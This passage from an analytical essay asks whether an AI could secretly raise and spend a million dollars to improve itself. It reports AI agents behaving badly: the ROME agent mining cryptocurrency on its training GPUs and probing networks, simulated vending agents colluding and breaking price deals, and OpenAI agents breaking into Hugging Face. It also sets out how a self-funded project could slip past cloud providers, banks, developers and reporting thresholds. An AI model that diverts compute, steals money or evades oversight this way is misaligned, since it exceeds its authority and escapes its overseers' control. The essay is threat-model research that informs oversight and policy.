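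AlphaEvolve runs on Gemini models, so this is a real feedback loop, but it is weak because halving the training time would take about 70 successive gains of 1 per cent. Faster training also makes a model cheaper to train, but no better at finding the next improvement unless the company spends the savings on more training or experiments.

Small gains are worth far more to Google than to a small project. A 0.7 per cent saving on a million-dollar budget is $7,000, so the search would have to cost less than that to be worthwhile. AlphaEvolve has also needed a lot of human help. According to *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), experts who used it for mathematics spent many months working out which constraints and scores would lead it to valid solutions.

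Anthropic reports much larger gains on a small test. It gives each model it releases a program that trains a small AI and asks the model to make the program run as fast as possible. The new program has to pass the same correctness checks as the old one. *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4 averaged a speed-up of about 3 times in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52 times in April 2026. A skilled human researcher needs four to eight hours to reach 4 times. Anthropic doesn't give the cost of the attempts.

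This is superhuman performance in one task and good evidence that AI can do some of the work in the scenario. However, a 52-fold speed-up is possible only if the starting program is very slow. A job that already uses 40 per cent of its chips' capacity can run at most 2.5 times faster through better use of those chips. Anthropic warns against reading the figure as a real-world training speed-up.

The rise from 3 to 52 isn't evidence of recursion either. It shows that newer models are better at speeding up code, but not that the faster code helped to produce those models. Anthropic trained the later models with its own staff and computing, and the task was the same each time.

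In March 2026 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy released autoresearch, which runs similar experiments on a single GPU. An agent changes the training program of a small language model, trains the model for five minutes and keeps the change if the model predicts text better. That allows about 12 experiments an hour. At $2.74 per GPU-hour, each experiment costs about 23 cents, plus the cost of the agent's tokens.

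Karpathy reported that in about two days of work on a small model, the agent found some 20 useful changes, which also worked on a model with twice as many layers. That is better evidence of a general improvement than a gain on the original model alone, although even the larger model was tiny by current standards. Together, the changes cut the time needed to train a model as good as GPT-2 by 11 per cent, from 2.02 hours to 1.80. The agent's own language model stayed the same, so the changes didn't make it a better researcher.

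*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) lists several related projects. In one, agents run by the company Prime Intellect beat the human baseline in the NanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train a small language model to a fixed standard as quickly as possible. In another, the company Weco used an automated loop to improve the tools and instructions of its own experimenting agent, and tested the changes on separate tasks. Weco's project is closer to recursion because the agent being improved is itself a tool for making improvements.

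### Research without a score to raise

In most of these experiments, people gave the agents a number to improve. Anthropic went further in April 2026 by giving a group of Claude agents the open AI safety problem of how a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The agents proposed their own hypotheses, designed experiments and shared their findings with each other.

The researchers scored the results by how much they closed the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and that of a strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23 per cent of the gap in roughly a week. The agents closed 97 per cent in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of computing. At that price, a million dollars would pay for about 55 such projects.

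The result is impressive, but the method didn't transfer cleanly to production-scale models. This is a serious problem for a team that can afford only small experiments, because it might not discover the failure until it has spent most of its money on a large training run. The agents also had a clear score to aim for, and humans had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules.

Kirgis and colleagues gave AI agents research questions with no score to optimize. These were the central questions of two papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but hadn't yet made public. One agent worked on each question for six days, with $3,000 to spend on its language model, further credits for GPUs and full internet access. The human researchers then reviewed the agents' papers as they would any conference submission.

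The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and did all the engineering without human help, but the authors rejected both papers, giving them 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had proposed sensible ideas, often close to those in the original papers, but dismissed them after testing them on small or artificial datasets. Both agents gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and never fundamentally changed direction afterwards.

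The agents sent their drafts to AI reviewers dozens of times and never received an acceptance. The reviews identified many of the faults that the human authors later found, but the agents mostly added caveats to the text instead of redesigning the experiments.

More money wouldn't have helped, because both agents left over half of their $3,000 unspent despite encouragement to use it. A million dollars would pay for more than 300 attempts at the full $3,000, not counting the GPUs. But somebody would have to recognise a good result among them, and the agents judged research badly. In mathematics, a computer can pick out the correct proofs, so the many failures in Epoch AI's Erdős test cost money but didn't mislead anyone.

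The experiment covered only two papers, and they were judged by reviewers who knew that an AI had written the submissions and who may have preferred their own approach to the question. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the projects with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own agent software and got a similar result, so the choice of model and software probably doesn't explain the failure. The results may not apply to the stronger models that have appeared since.

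Some evidence suggests that AI judgement is improving. Anthropic collected 129 moments in real research sessions when a human researcher had taken an unhelpful detour, and asked its models what they would have done next. Another Claude model, which could see how each session had turned out, preferred the suggestion from the best model of November 2025 to the researcher's choice in 51 per cent of cases, and Mythos Preview's in 64 per cent.

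Those moments favoured the AI because Anthropic had chosen ones where the human had made a mistake. In another 127 cases, where the human had made a good decision, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20 per cent of the time. An AI that replaced the researcher completely would have avoided some of the researcher's mistakes but made many new ones.

### The companies' own figures

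Anthropic reported in September 2026 that Claude "led" 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. People still supervised that work, and Anthropic used its own models to classify it. No published measurement shows that AI has caused a sustained doubling in the pace of AI progress.

These two facts are compatible. If the 26 per cent had taken no time and the rest as long as before, the whole would have taken 74 per cent of the original time, making progress about 1.35 times as fast (1 ÷ 0.74). To double the pace, AI would have to eliminate half of the total time. The real effect could be larger, because AI also helps with work that people lead, or smaller, because the work that Claude leads still takes time and computing. The share of work that AI leads is therefore a poor measure of recursion.

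The typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, and Claude wrote most of it. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. People also couldn't review the code as fast as Claude wrote it, which created a new delay.

Anthropic argues that progress could accelerate even if Claude never develops good research judgement. Major new ideas arrive years apart, and most of the work in between is trying something, finding out what breaks and fixing it. If AI does nearly all of that, each human researcher can direct much more work. This argument is plausible for a company with thousands of employees, but it depends on people choosing the research direction. The AI in the million-dollar scenario would not have to wait for human reviewers, but it would also lack their judgement.

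## How an AI could obtain a million dollars

The AI in the scenario has to raise the money before its redesign is finished, so its chances depend on what unimproved models can do. It could earn the money, receive it from someone who wants to help, steal it, or do without it by using other people's computers. The best measurements of these abilities concern paid work.

### Freelance jobs

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tests whether AI agents can complete jobs that people have already done for money. Its 240 projects, most of them from experienced freelancers on the job platform Upwork, include architecture, product design, video, games and data analysis. The agent gets the client's written brief and files. Three people compare its work with what the freelancer delivered and decide by majority whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's work. The automation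 rate is the share of projects that pass.

The freelancers' work had cost $143,991 in total. Half of the projects cost $200 or less, but a few cost over $10,000, and the average project took a person about 29 hours.

When the index came out in October 2025, the best agent, Manus, had an automation rate of 2.5 per cent. The Center for AI Safety, which runs the index with the data company Scale AI, reports in *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* that Claude Fable 5 reached 15.8 per cent in July 2026. In the ranking of 10 November, Claude Fable 5.2 had 41.3 per cent, compared with 21.3 for Claude Opus 5.5 and 20.8 for GPT-6 Astra, according to *Gaat AI al het thuiswerk overnemen?* (2026) on the Dutch news site Welingelichte Kringen. The best score has therefore doubled about every three months. It can double only once more, to 83 per cent.

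The automation rate measures the share of projects completed, not the share of money earned, so Fable 5.2 would not necessarily earn 41 per cent of the $143,991. Manus's six accepted projects were worth $1,720, or about $287 each, compared with an average of $600 for the whole set. They made up 2.5 per cent of the projects but only 1.2 per cent of the money. If newer models also do better on the cheaper projects, their automation rates overstate their share of the money by a similar factor.

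An AI that starts from downloaded weights may be able to earn nearly as much as a closed model, at least from well-defined tasks. Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1* covers 122 professional tasks whose results can be checked. Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro scores 43.4 per cent, the same as the closed Opus 5.5. The leader, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, scores 45.9 per cent.

### How long a million would take

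An agent pays for its computing on every job it attempts, but the client pays only for work that is good enough:

profit per attempt = automation rate × price − running cost

In July the Center for AI Safety allowed the agents $50 of computing per project, or $150 for Fable 5, whose tokens cost more. It chose these limits so that most projects would finish without reaching them. Fable 5.2 is cheaper than its predecessor Fable 5.1, at $8 per million tokens read and $40 per million written, according to thezvi, in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, so $150 is probably a cautious figure. Suppose that one agent attempts one project a day, since the Center allows up to 24 hours for each:

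1. $143,991 ÷ 240 = $600 for an average project.
2. 0.413 × $600 = $248 of expected income per attempt.
3. $248 − $150 = $98 of profit.
4. $1,000,000 ÷ $98 = about 10,200 attempts, or 28 years.

The result depends heavily on the price of the accepted jobs and on the running costs.

| Average price of an accepted job | Time at $150 per attempt | Time at $50 per attempt |
|---|---|---|
| $600 | 28 years | 14 years |
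| $287 | never, as it loses $32 a day | 40 years |

On the same assumptions, Fable 5 would have lost money in July, earning an average of $95 per attempt and spending up to $150. A cheaper model with a lower score can also be the better choice. If Opus 5.5 needed only $50 per project, it would make a profit of $78 per attempt, not far below Fable 5.2's $98, even though its automation rate is about half of Fable 5.2's.

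A hundred copies of Fable 5.2 working in parallel could earn the million in a little over three months at $98 per attempt. But they would have to find a hundred new jobs every day and spend up to $15,000 a day on computing before any client paid. They would also deliver unacceptable work about 6,000 times along the way. A human freelancer with that record would soon have trouble finding clients, and so would a hundred accounts that all failed in similar ways.

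The agent could avoid most of the failures if it knew which jobs it could do. Attempting only those would raise its profit to $450 a day and cut the time needed to earn a million dollars from 28 years to about six. But current models are bad at judging such work. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge from a frontier model and adjusted it until it agreed with people about older agents' work. The judge accepted 17.9 per cent of GPT-5.5's projects, while human evaluators accepted 6.3 per cent. In one project, GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture of a bathroom, made with an image generator, and a malformed 3D model that the picture was supposed to be based on. A judge has to open the 3D model in the right program to notice the problem.

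### Whether clients would keep paying

For every project in the index, a client has already written a clear brief. The index leaves out some kinds of work, including jobs that involve talking to the client and work whose results take months to appear (Scale Labs, *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*). In *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) expect progress on such tests to accompany real usefulness, but warn that the tasks are too self-contained for a high score to mean full automation of a profession. In November 2026, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on actual work from Epoch AI, and none met the standard that Epoch AI sets for its employees.

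The price may be the bigger problem for the calculation. The $600 is what clients paid people, mostly within the five years before the index came out. If anyone can buy the same result from Fable 5.2 for $150 of computing, a client has little reason to pay an unknown seller four times as much. Competition between sellers who use the same model should push the price down towards the cost of running it, plus something for finding the client and checking the work. An AI could keep a large profit margin if it were much better than the models everyone else can use, but in the scenario it becomes better only after spending the million.

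There are already some signs of this pressure. SmarterArticles' *Your Expertise Is Now a Commodity* (2026) describes a study by Auyon Siddiq and Niuniu Zhang of nearly 2.3 million Upwork contracts between 2021 and March 2026. Demand for the kinds of work most exposed to language models fell by about 7 per cent after ChatGPT appeared. Education, experience and client ratings became worse predictors of who got hired, while the hourly rate became a better one. That would help an AI with no work history get its first jobs, provided it charged very little. PYMNTS's *The Wage to Wallet™ Index*, a September 2026 survey, found that 28.7 per cent of digital freelancers had been asked to lower their rates because AI could do the work more cheaply.

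In the same survey, though, 45 per cent of digital freelancers had more work than a year earlier, and 15 per cent had less. More than a third had been asked to fix or finish something an AI had produced. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a study with Upwork, found that AI-related projects had larger budgets and took more hours. An AI that could take on those projects might find better-paid work than the index suggests.

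The freelancers who supplied the index had worked an average of 2,341 hours on Upwork and earned an average of $23,364. On average, 43 of them together had earned about a million dollars over their whole time on the platform.

### Running a business

Vending-Bench 2, by the AI safety company Andon Labs, tests whether an agent can manage a vending machine for a simulated year. The agent orders goods, sets prices and negotiates with suppliers, some of whom try to cheat it. According to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, deliveries may arrive late or not at all, customers demand refunds, and the score is the agent's final balance, averaged over five runs. *Vending-Bench 2 Tests AI Long-Term Business Coherence* reports that the agent starts with $500 and writes 60 to 100 million tokens in a run.

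Andon Labs has also let Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 run competing vending machines on the same simulated street. The models agreed on prices by email, and GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price that it soon undercut. Vending Times reports in *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) that Opus 5 did best, with an average of $11,182. At that rate, Opus 5 would take 89 years to earn a million dollars.

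If the competition also started with $500, Opus 5 multiplied its money 22-fold in a year, to $11,182. It couldn't repeat that with one vending machine, because having more money wouldn't bring in 22 times as many customers. Growing at the same rate would take it to $250,000 after another year and over $5 million after two, but would require hundreds of machines, good places to put them and people to fill them.

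Real customers have been harder to handle than simulated ones. Andon Labs and Anthropic put one agent in charge of a kiosk in a newspaper's offices and made another its chief executive. The kiosk started with $1,000 and, according to Futurism, the AI bought a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish, and ended in financial ruin. The models in that experiment are now several generations old, so it is better evidence of the difference between simulations and offices than of what Fable 5.2 would do.

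Newer models can at least plan a more promising business. One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* describes asking Fable 5.2 to launch one that would make at least $20,000 a year and take no more than 20 minutes of the owner's time each month. The model considered 22 ideas and chose a newsletter that tells equipment sellers which parks and water projects local governments are about to fund. It read the public agendas of 201 city and county governments to write the first issues, set prices, and wrote a marketing plan. The preparation is impressive, but nobody had yet shown that customers would pay. Even if the business made its target of $20,000 a year, it would take 50 years to make a million dollars, so an AI would need 50 such businesses to make that much in a year.

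Unlike a freelance job, an online business lets an agent sell the same newsletter or program to thousands of customers. Human founders sometimes earn a million dollars this way within a year, and an AI might too. The chance of such a success matters much more than the average income, but neither the freelance tests nor the vending tests measure it.

### Gifts, investors and partners

An AI has already acquired more than a million dollars through gifts, at least on paper. Truth Terminal is a language model that posts on X under its own name. Andy Ayrey, a New Zealander, set it up in 2024. That July, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen sent it $50,000 in bitcoin. In October, an anonymous person created a cryptocurrency based on a joke religion that Truth Terminal had been promoting. Supporters sent some of the coins to its wallet, and its holdings passed a million dollars as the price rose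 sharply.

Truth Terminal had no superhuman ability, and the money came mostly from luck and a speculative craze. Many other AI personas have asked for attention since then and received almost nothing, so one success is a poor guide to the odds. A large holding of a joke currency is also worth less than its market price suggests, because selling it quickly drives the price down. The AI didn't control its own affairs, since Ayrey managed the wallet and reviewed the posts. Although the case shows that an AI can attract a million dollars, it doesn't show that one can do so unnoticed, because everyone involved knew they were giving money to an AI and the publicity was the reason they did it.

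An AI that posed as a human founder could attract less attention, but investors usually want to meet the founders, and a company needs people who can sign for it. There is no well-documented case of an AI raising a large investment this way. Cloud companies also give new businesses free credits, worth a few hundred thousand dollars in some programmes, which would cover a good part of the budget. These credits go to registered companies after some checks, so the AI would probably need a person to act for it here too.

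A wealthy enthusiast, a research group or a company might give an AI a million dollars of computing to see what it does. This is by far the easiest source, and the AI would only need to seem worth the money. But the backer would know about the project, so it would stay secret only if they kept quiet or misunderstood what the computing was for.

Start-ups working on self-improving AI raised hundreds of millions of dollars in 2026. Ricursive Intelligence, whose founders want AI to design the chips it runs on, raised $300 million in January, enough for 300 projects of a million dollars each. A lack of money is therefore unlikely to stop a credible team from trying the idea.

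The same investments are also evidence against the scenario, because the people closest to the problem evidently expect to need far more than a million dollars. The evidence is only moderate, since much of the money pays for salaries and for keeping up with rivals, and founders have good reasons to take as much as investors will offer. Still, anyone who believed a million dollars was enough could easily raise it and try.

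### Acting without a partner

An AI without human help would need to manage accounts, payments and rented machines. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests the skills a model would need to copy itself to new computers and keep running there, including obtaining money and computing. In AISI's controlled settings, the best models' success rate rose from under 5 per cent to over 60 per cent in two years. In RepliBench, AISI's 2025 set of these tests, models could already rent a machine from a cloud company, but they struggled with identity checks and with keeping copies running for long.

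An AI that succeeds at 60 per cent of separate tasks is much less likely to complete a plan that needs several of them. If a plan has four steps and the AI has a 60 per cent chance of completing each, its chance of completing the plan is 0.6⁴, or 13 per cent. The AI could do better by retrying failed steps, but in real life a failed attempt may get an account closed or alert somebody. AISI's simplified environments leave out most of these consequences because they are designed to measure skills one at a time.

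The Rogue Replication Timeline, a fictional variant of *AI 2027*, has about 100,000 AIs operating without human control by November 2026, with 70 per cent of them working to earn money. Nothing on that scale had become public by then. To raise a million dollars together, the 70,000 earners would each need only about $14 after covering their own costs. On the trillion-weight machine described earlier, which serves 70 sessions for $384,000 a year, a session costs about $5,500. The earners would therefore have to bring in $384 million a year just to keep running, and whether they had $14 each left over would depend on the same narrow margins as for a single freelancer.

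An AI could also steal the money, which would not require satisfied customers. Few published studies measure how much an AI could steal, and those that do rely on simulations. In December 2025 Anthropic reported that AI agents had examined 2,849 recently released programs that handle cryptocurrency and found previously unknown flaws in two of them. The agents took $3,694 in simulation, and GPT-5's share of the search cost $3,476 in computing, so it would barely have made a profit. Models have since become much better at this kind of work, and stolen sums vary enormously, so the result is a poor guide to what a current model could steal.

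Stealing a million dollars and keeping it also takes more than technical skill. The *June 2026 progress report* (2026) from METR, a research organisation that tests what AI agents can do, found that agents could recreate complex programs that would take people weeks, but were significantly weaker at strategic judgement, stealth and predicting what an opponent would do. Crime depends more on those skills than honest work does, and a victim has more reason than a dissatisfied client to find out who is responsible.

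### Computing that belongs to someone else

An AI that can use other people's chips doesn't need the money. The clearest known case is ROME, an agent that a team at Alibaba was training by reinforcement learning in sealed-off software environments. *Let It Flow* (2025), the team's paper, reports that the agent used some of the GPUs assigned to its training to mine cryptocurrency, which means doing calculations that a currency's network rewards with new coins.

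The developers had not asked for this, and none of the tasks required it. They learned of it when the firewall of Alibaba's cloud service reported a burst of violations from the training servers. Some of the traffic looked like cryptocurrency mining, and some was probing the internal network. The team first suspected a cause such as a wrong setting or an outside attacker, but the violations kept coming back at irregular times in several training runs. The developers then compared the times of the alerts with their training records and found that the traffic coincided with episodes in which the agent was running code. They also found in the model's logs that it had started the actions responsible. In one instance, it had also opened a connection to a computer outside Alibaba.

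ROME shows that an agent can start diverting computing power without being told to. It is weaker evidence that an agent would raise money for a purpose. The developers call the behaviour a side effect of training with tools, and they do not report how much the agent mined or any sign that it had a use for the coins. ROME was also not particularly capable. It solved 57.4 per cent of the problems in SWE-bench Verified and under a quarter of those in Terminal-Bench 2.0.

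An AI trying to improve itself would have little reason to use chips for mining, since it could run its own experiments on them. A million dollars rents 500 H100s for a month, which is 1 per cent of a cluster of 50,000. Anthropic spent a million dollars about every 40 minutes on training, research and free users in the first half of 2026. An AI with access to a large company's research machines would therefore need only a tiny share of them, and it might get that share openly, for the kind of research that Claude already leads at Anthropic.

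Diverted computing is therefore a more plausible source than freelance work for an AI that runs inside a large laboratory, but it isn't available to one on a rented server. The million-dollar price in the scenario also matters less, because an AI with this kind of access could take ten million dollars of computing almost as easily, until somebody checked what the chips were doing. At Alibaba, the first warning came from network traffic, and the developers say the training curves had not revealed the problem.

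## Whether spending a million dollars on computing would be noticed

Alibaba's developers found out about ROME because its traffic set off a firewall. An AI that paid for its computing would look like an ordinary customer, but it could still attract the interest of the cloud company that rents out the chips, the bank that handles the payments, the government, and its own developer.

### A million dollars on the provider's books

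Amazon Web Services (AWS), the largest cloud company, had sales of $46 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to TheWrap's *Amazon Shares Sink Over 5% on Earnings Miss*. That is about $500 million a day, or a million dollars roughly every three minutes. At that rate, AWS would sell $184 billion a year, which is 184,000 times the project's whole budget. Amazon (2026) reported a yearly rate of $169 billion for the previous quarter. The increase of $15 billion in three months equals the spending of 15,000 new customers at a million dollars a year each.

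A million dollars would be a larger share of AWS's AI business than of its total sales, which also include storage, databases and much else. At a small provider with yearly sales of $20 million, it would be 5 per cent of revenue, and the managers would probably know the customer's name. Cloud companies bill each customer separately, so whether they noticed the project would depend more on how unusual a million-dollar customer is than on its share of revenue.

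Neither a million-dollar bill nor a sudden jump in spending would stand out much among customers who buy tokens from Anthropic. The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026) reports from the company's October 2026 prospectus that more than 1,900 customers each brought in at least $1 million in the 12 months to September. More than 11,900 brought in at least $100,000, compared with more than 950 a year earlier. As a group, existing customers were spending about nine times as much as they had a year earlier.

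Renting a large block of chips would attract more attention than renting a few. During the shortage of early 2026, an order for 500 H100s, or 63 servers, would have involved sales staff, who would have asked when the customer needed the machines and for how long. Renting 42 chips for a year takes only six servers.

### What each party looks at

A cloud company wants to know whether the customer can pay and whether the payment card is stolen. It usually limits how many GPUs a new account can rent until it approves an increase. It also watches for attacks launched from its machines. It can see how many chips a customer uses, for how long, and how much data goes in and out. It generally promises not to read customers' programs and files, because hospitals, banks and even competitors keep confidential data on its machines. It might guess that a customer is training a model, but it wouldn't normally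 know what the model is for.

Banks have to identify their customers and watch for money from crime. American banks have long had to report transactions of $5,000 or more if they suspect a crime. But a cloud bill is a normal business expense, so a bank is more likely to ask where the million dollars came from than what the computing is for. Its checks therefore matter most if the AI stole the money or opened accounts under a false identity.

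The developer of a closed model is best placed to understand the project, because the AI's instructions and answers pass through the developer's computers. OpenAI and Anthropic run automated filters on this traffic, but designed them mainly to catch misuse such as cyberattacks and weapons research. Many of their customers routinely write and test AI programs, so the project may not stand out. If the AI runs on downloaded weights, its developer receives no record of what it does.

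The government mostly depends on what these companies report, and the laws require them to report on AI training only above a certain amount of computing.

### Reporting duties and their thresholds

President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI required companies to tell the government about any model that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train. For models that learned mainly from biological sequences such as DNA, the threshold was 10²³. Companies also had to report any computing cluster with a peak speed above 10²⁰ FLOP/s, the peak speed of about 100,000 H100s. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

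The table compares the order and its successors with the 5 × 10²³ FLOP that a million dollars buys. The costs use the October 2026 rental price.

| Rule | Threshold in FLOP | Cost of reaching it | Million-dollar project | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US executive order | 10²⁶ | $190 million | 200 times below | revoked |
| EU AI Act, systemic risk | 10²⁵ | $19 million | 20 times below | in force |
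| EU guideline, general-purpose models | 10²³ | $190,000 | 5 times above | in use |
| California's SB 53 | 10²⁶ | $190 million | 200 times below | in force |
| New York's RAISE Act | 10²⁶ | $190 million | 200 times below | takes effect in January 2027 |

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer has to notify the European Commission within two weeks and assess the model for serious dangers. The Commission's guidelines use a lower threshold, 10²³ FLOP, as a rough sign that a model is general-purpose, provided it can generate language or turn text into images or video.

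A language model trained for a million dollars would therefore count as general-purpose. If it went on the European market, its developer would have to write technical documentation, publish a summary of the training data and have a copyright policy. The Act exempts research and development before that point, so the authorities would learn little from these requirements about a training run still in progress.

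Under the guidelines, people who modify somebody else's model also become responsible for it as a new provider if the modification takes more than a third of the computing used for the original. For Kimi K2.5, that threshold is about 1.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, nearly four times what the budget buys.

California and New York set their strictest rules for companies with yearly revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish their safety plans and report serious safety incidents, within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York. The laws could still matter if the AI began as a large company's own model, because the company would have to report some kinds of loss of control however little the AI spent.

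Identity checks don't depend on the size of the training run. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed requiring American cloud companies and their foreign resellers to verify the identities of their foreign customers. The bureau compared this requirement to the "know your customer" checks in other industries, which help prevent fraud, theft and the funding of terrorism. The proposal would also have required cloud companies to report foreign customers who trained large models with dangerous cyber abilities.

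According to Akin Gump's *Commerce Issues Proposed Rule on “Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities” and Artificial Intelligence*, the Commerce Department based its proposed rule partly on a 2021 order and partly on Biden's AI order. In March 2025, AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in a database of AI laws, still listed the rule as not enacted.

An identity check would be a real obstacle to an AI acting alone, since models struggled with such checks in the UK government's 2025 tests. It would be less of an obstacle if a person or a registered company rented the chips for the AI. The cloud company would have a genuine name on file, which would help investigators later but wouldn't reveal what the customer was doing.

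### Why the thresholds are so high

Lawmakers based their thresholds on training computing because a developer can calculate it before a run begins, whereas nobody can measure a model's dangerous abilities until it exists. More computing also tends to produce more capable models. Only a few companies can afford the largest runs, and neither the United States nor the European Union was trying to find small projects. GPT-4, the leading model when officials were drafting these rules, took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train. The American threshold was about five times that amount, so it would apply only to the next generation, while the European threshold was half that amount and covered GPT-4.

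Critics object that a fixed threshold covers less and less as methods improve. Suppose the computing needed for a given capability falls threefold a year. At October 2026 chip prices, a million dollars would then be enough by August 2028 to train a model as capable as one that took 10²⁶ FLOP with the methods of October 2023. If the computing needed fell 16-fold a year, as Scher's median suggests, this would already have been possible in September 2025. In both cases, training the model would take 1/200 of the computing at which legislators set the threshold.

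Governments can lower a threshold, and the European Commission has the power to do so. But a threshold of 10²³ FLOP would apply to anyone who spent $190,000 on training, including many companies and universities whose models pose no unusual danger. A threshold also can't distinguish a routine model from the kind of new design the scenario depends on, which gets much more from the same computing.

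### Limits that would reach a small project

Two related proposals from MIRI would cover a million-dollar project. In one, Yudkowsky and Soares suggest a limit of about eight unmonitored H100s per person on the If Anyone Builds It website. A million dollars could rent five times as many for a year, but their wording concerns ownership, so a rule would have to include rented chips to apply.

They argue that nobody should try to find out exactly how large a data centre can be before it becomes risky, though they don't claim that nine chips are dangerous. A limit set too low would cause trouble for a few people with interesting projects, while they expect a limit set too high to lead to everyone's death. This reasoning makes sense for someone who thinks a small cluster could plausibly produce a superintelligence. Someone who puts the chance at one in a billion would weigh the same outcomes and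 reach a different conclusion, so the argument can't show how likely the scenario is.

A more detailed proposal comes from Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. It describes a treaty led by the United States and China with the following limits:

- Training above 10²⁴ FLOP is illegal. This would rule out new models on the scale of DeepSeek's R1, which took about 4 × 10²⁴.
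- Training between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP needs approval and monitoring.
- Training below 10²² FLOP needs neither.
- Nobody may keep more than 16 H100s, or chips with the same total power, outside a monitored site.

A training run that used the whole million dollars would fall in the middle range, which is monitored, and would use half the amount of computing that is illegal. At the October price, the monitored range starts at $19,000. The limit on chips makes the ban on large runs harder to evade, because 16 H100s would need about five years to do 10²⁴ FLOP at 40 per cent utilisation.

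Inspectors would also check methods, allowing medium-sized runs to use only approved techniques and treating an unfamiliar algorithm as evidence of illegal research. This check suits the scenario much better than a threshold does, because the redesign would be unfamiliar by definition.

The treaty also bans research that could lead to superintelligence, because better methods mean inspectors have to watch smaller clusters. If the size they have to watch shrinks threefold a year, the rate Scher and colleagues use, the limit of 16 H100s would have to fall to a single chip after two and a half years. At Scher's later estimate of 20-fold a year, this would take 11 months. The next step would be to monitor home computers, which Scher and colleagues consider morally undesirable and perhaps impossible.

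Progress can also come in jumps. They cite an estimate that the transformer alone cut the computing needed by a factor of 7.2, or about two years' progress at the usual rate. A jump like that might give inspectors no time to adjust. They accept that the treaty would fail if a completely different kind of AI needed far less computing. Byrnes expects that kind of AI, which helps explain why he thinks regulation could at best delay it.

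### Cost, privacy and feasibility

A monitoring limit of 16 chips would affect any organisation with more than two full servers. Scher and colleagues put the price of 16 H100s at about $500,000 in 2025, which many start-ups and university departments can afford. These organisations could keep using their chips at monitored sites, but they would have to let inspectors check whether the chips were running existing models or training new ones. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that these checks could leak sensitive information. They also expect costs to industry and financial markets, and the loss of some useful AI.

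The privacy objection concerns individuals as well as business secrets. Governments would enforce the research ban by using interviews, whistle-blowers and intelligence gathering to monitor the thousands or tens of thousands of people with the necessary skills. A state could misuse these powers against people it dislikes. Scher and colleagues reply that superintelligence in the hands of one company or government would concentrate power far more, and that narrow legal powers and control by several countries would reduce the danger. Their reply is strongest if superintelligence is near, because if it is decades away, people would live with the surveillance for all that time.

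Feasibility depends on finding the chips. New ones come from a small number of factories, so governments could track them from the start. Chips already sold are scattered around the world, and Scher and colleagues propose to locate them through sales records, compulsory declarations, power use and inspections. They reject voluntary registration because neither the United States nor China would trust the other's declarations. Devices that could report a chip's use remotely are still at an early stage, so inspectors would at first need physical access.

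None of these proposals has been put in place. Scher and colleagues say that the political will for such a treaty is lacking, and they suggest building up to it in stages. Anyone estimating whether governments would notice a million-dollar project in 2026 should therefore consider only the laws in force. For a project in 2031, it would be reasonable to give the proposals some weight.

### A bill and its purpose

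The cloud company would at least record the spending in its accounts when it billed the customer. To stop the project, someone would also have to understand in time what the money was for.

A self-improving AI would be hard to spot among the many innocent customers who spend as much. Suppose a reviewer examines 1,900 customers who each spend a million dollars a year, and one of them is a self-improving AI. The reviewer has an 80 per cent chance of flagging the AI, but also wrongly flags 5 per cent of the others. That produces about 95 false alarms and, on average, 0.8 real ones, so fewer than one alarm in a hundred is real. A closer look at everyone flagged might identify the AI, but a busy reviewer who has just dismissed 50 alarms may well dismiss the next one too.

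A reviewer with access to the customer's code and experiments would make fewer mistakes, but the customer would have less privacy. Even then, the work might look like normal AI research, because it mostly would be, except that no person would be directing it.

Estimates often mistakenly treat any record as detection. The project keeps running if nobody reads the log file or if somebody closes the alert. One way to catch this mistake is to ask when someone with the power to stop the activity learned what it was. OpenAI's incidents in the summer of 2026 are useful because some of those dates are public.

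### The attack on Hugging Face

Hugging Face hosts AI models and datasets that people can download. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into its systems while trying to complete tests of their hacking skills. The attack lasted from 9 to 13 July (Fortune, 2026). The agents took about 17,600 actions, most of which failed.

OpenAI had earlier signs that something was wrong. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), one of its teams had seen an agent using an improvised message board in late May, and other agents reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a security tool flagged suspicious activity. Staff traced it to agents using the message board to move through the network, but decided they didn't need to stop the test. The attack on Hugging Face began 12 days later.

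Hugging Face announced on 16 July that autonomous AI agents had attacked it. OpenAI got in touch to ask whether it was affected, without knowing that the agents were its own. According to Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, OpenAI found out on 20 July, after it asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen login details and learned that Hugging Face had already cancelled them because the attackers had used them.

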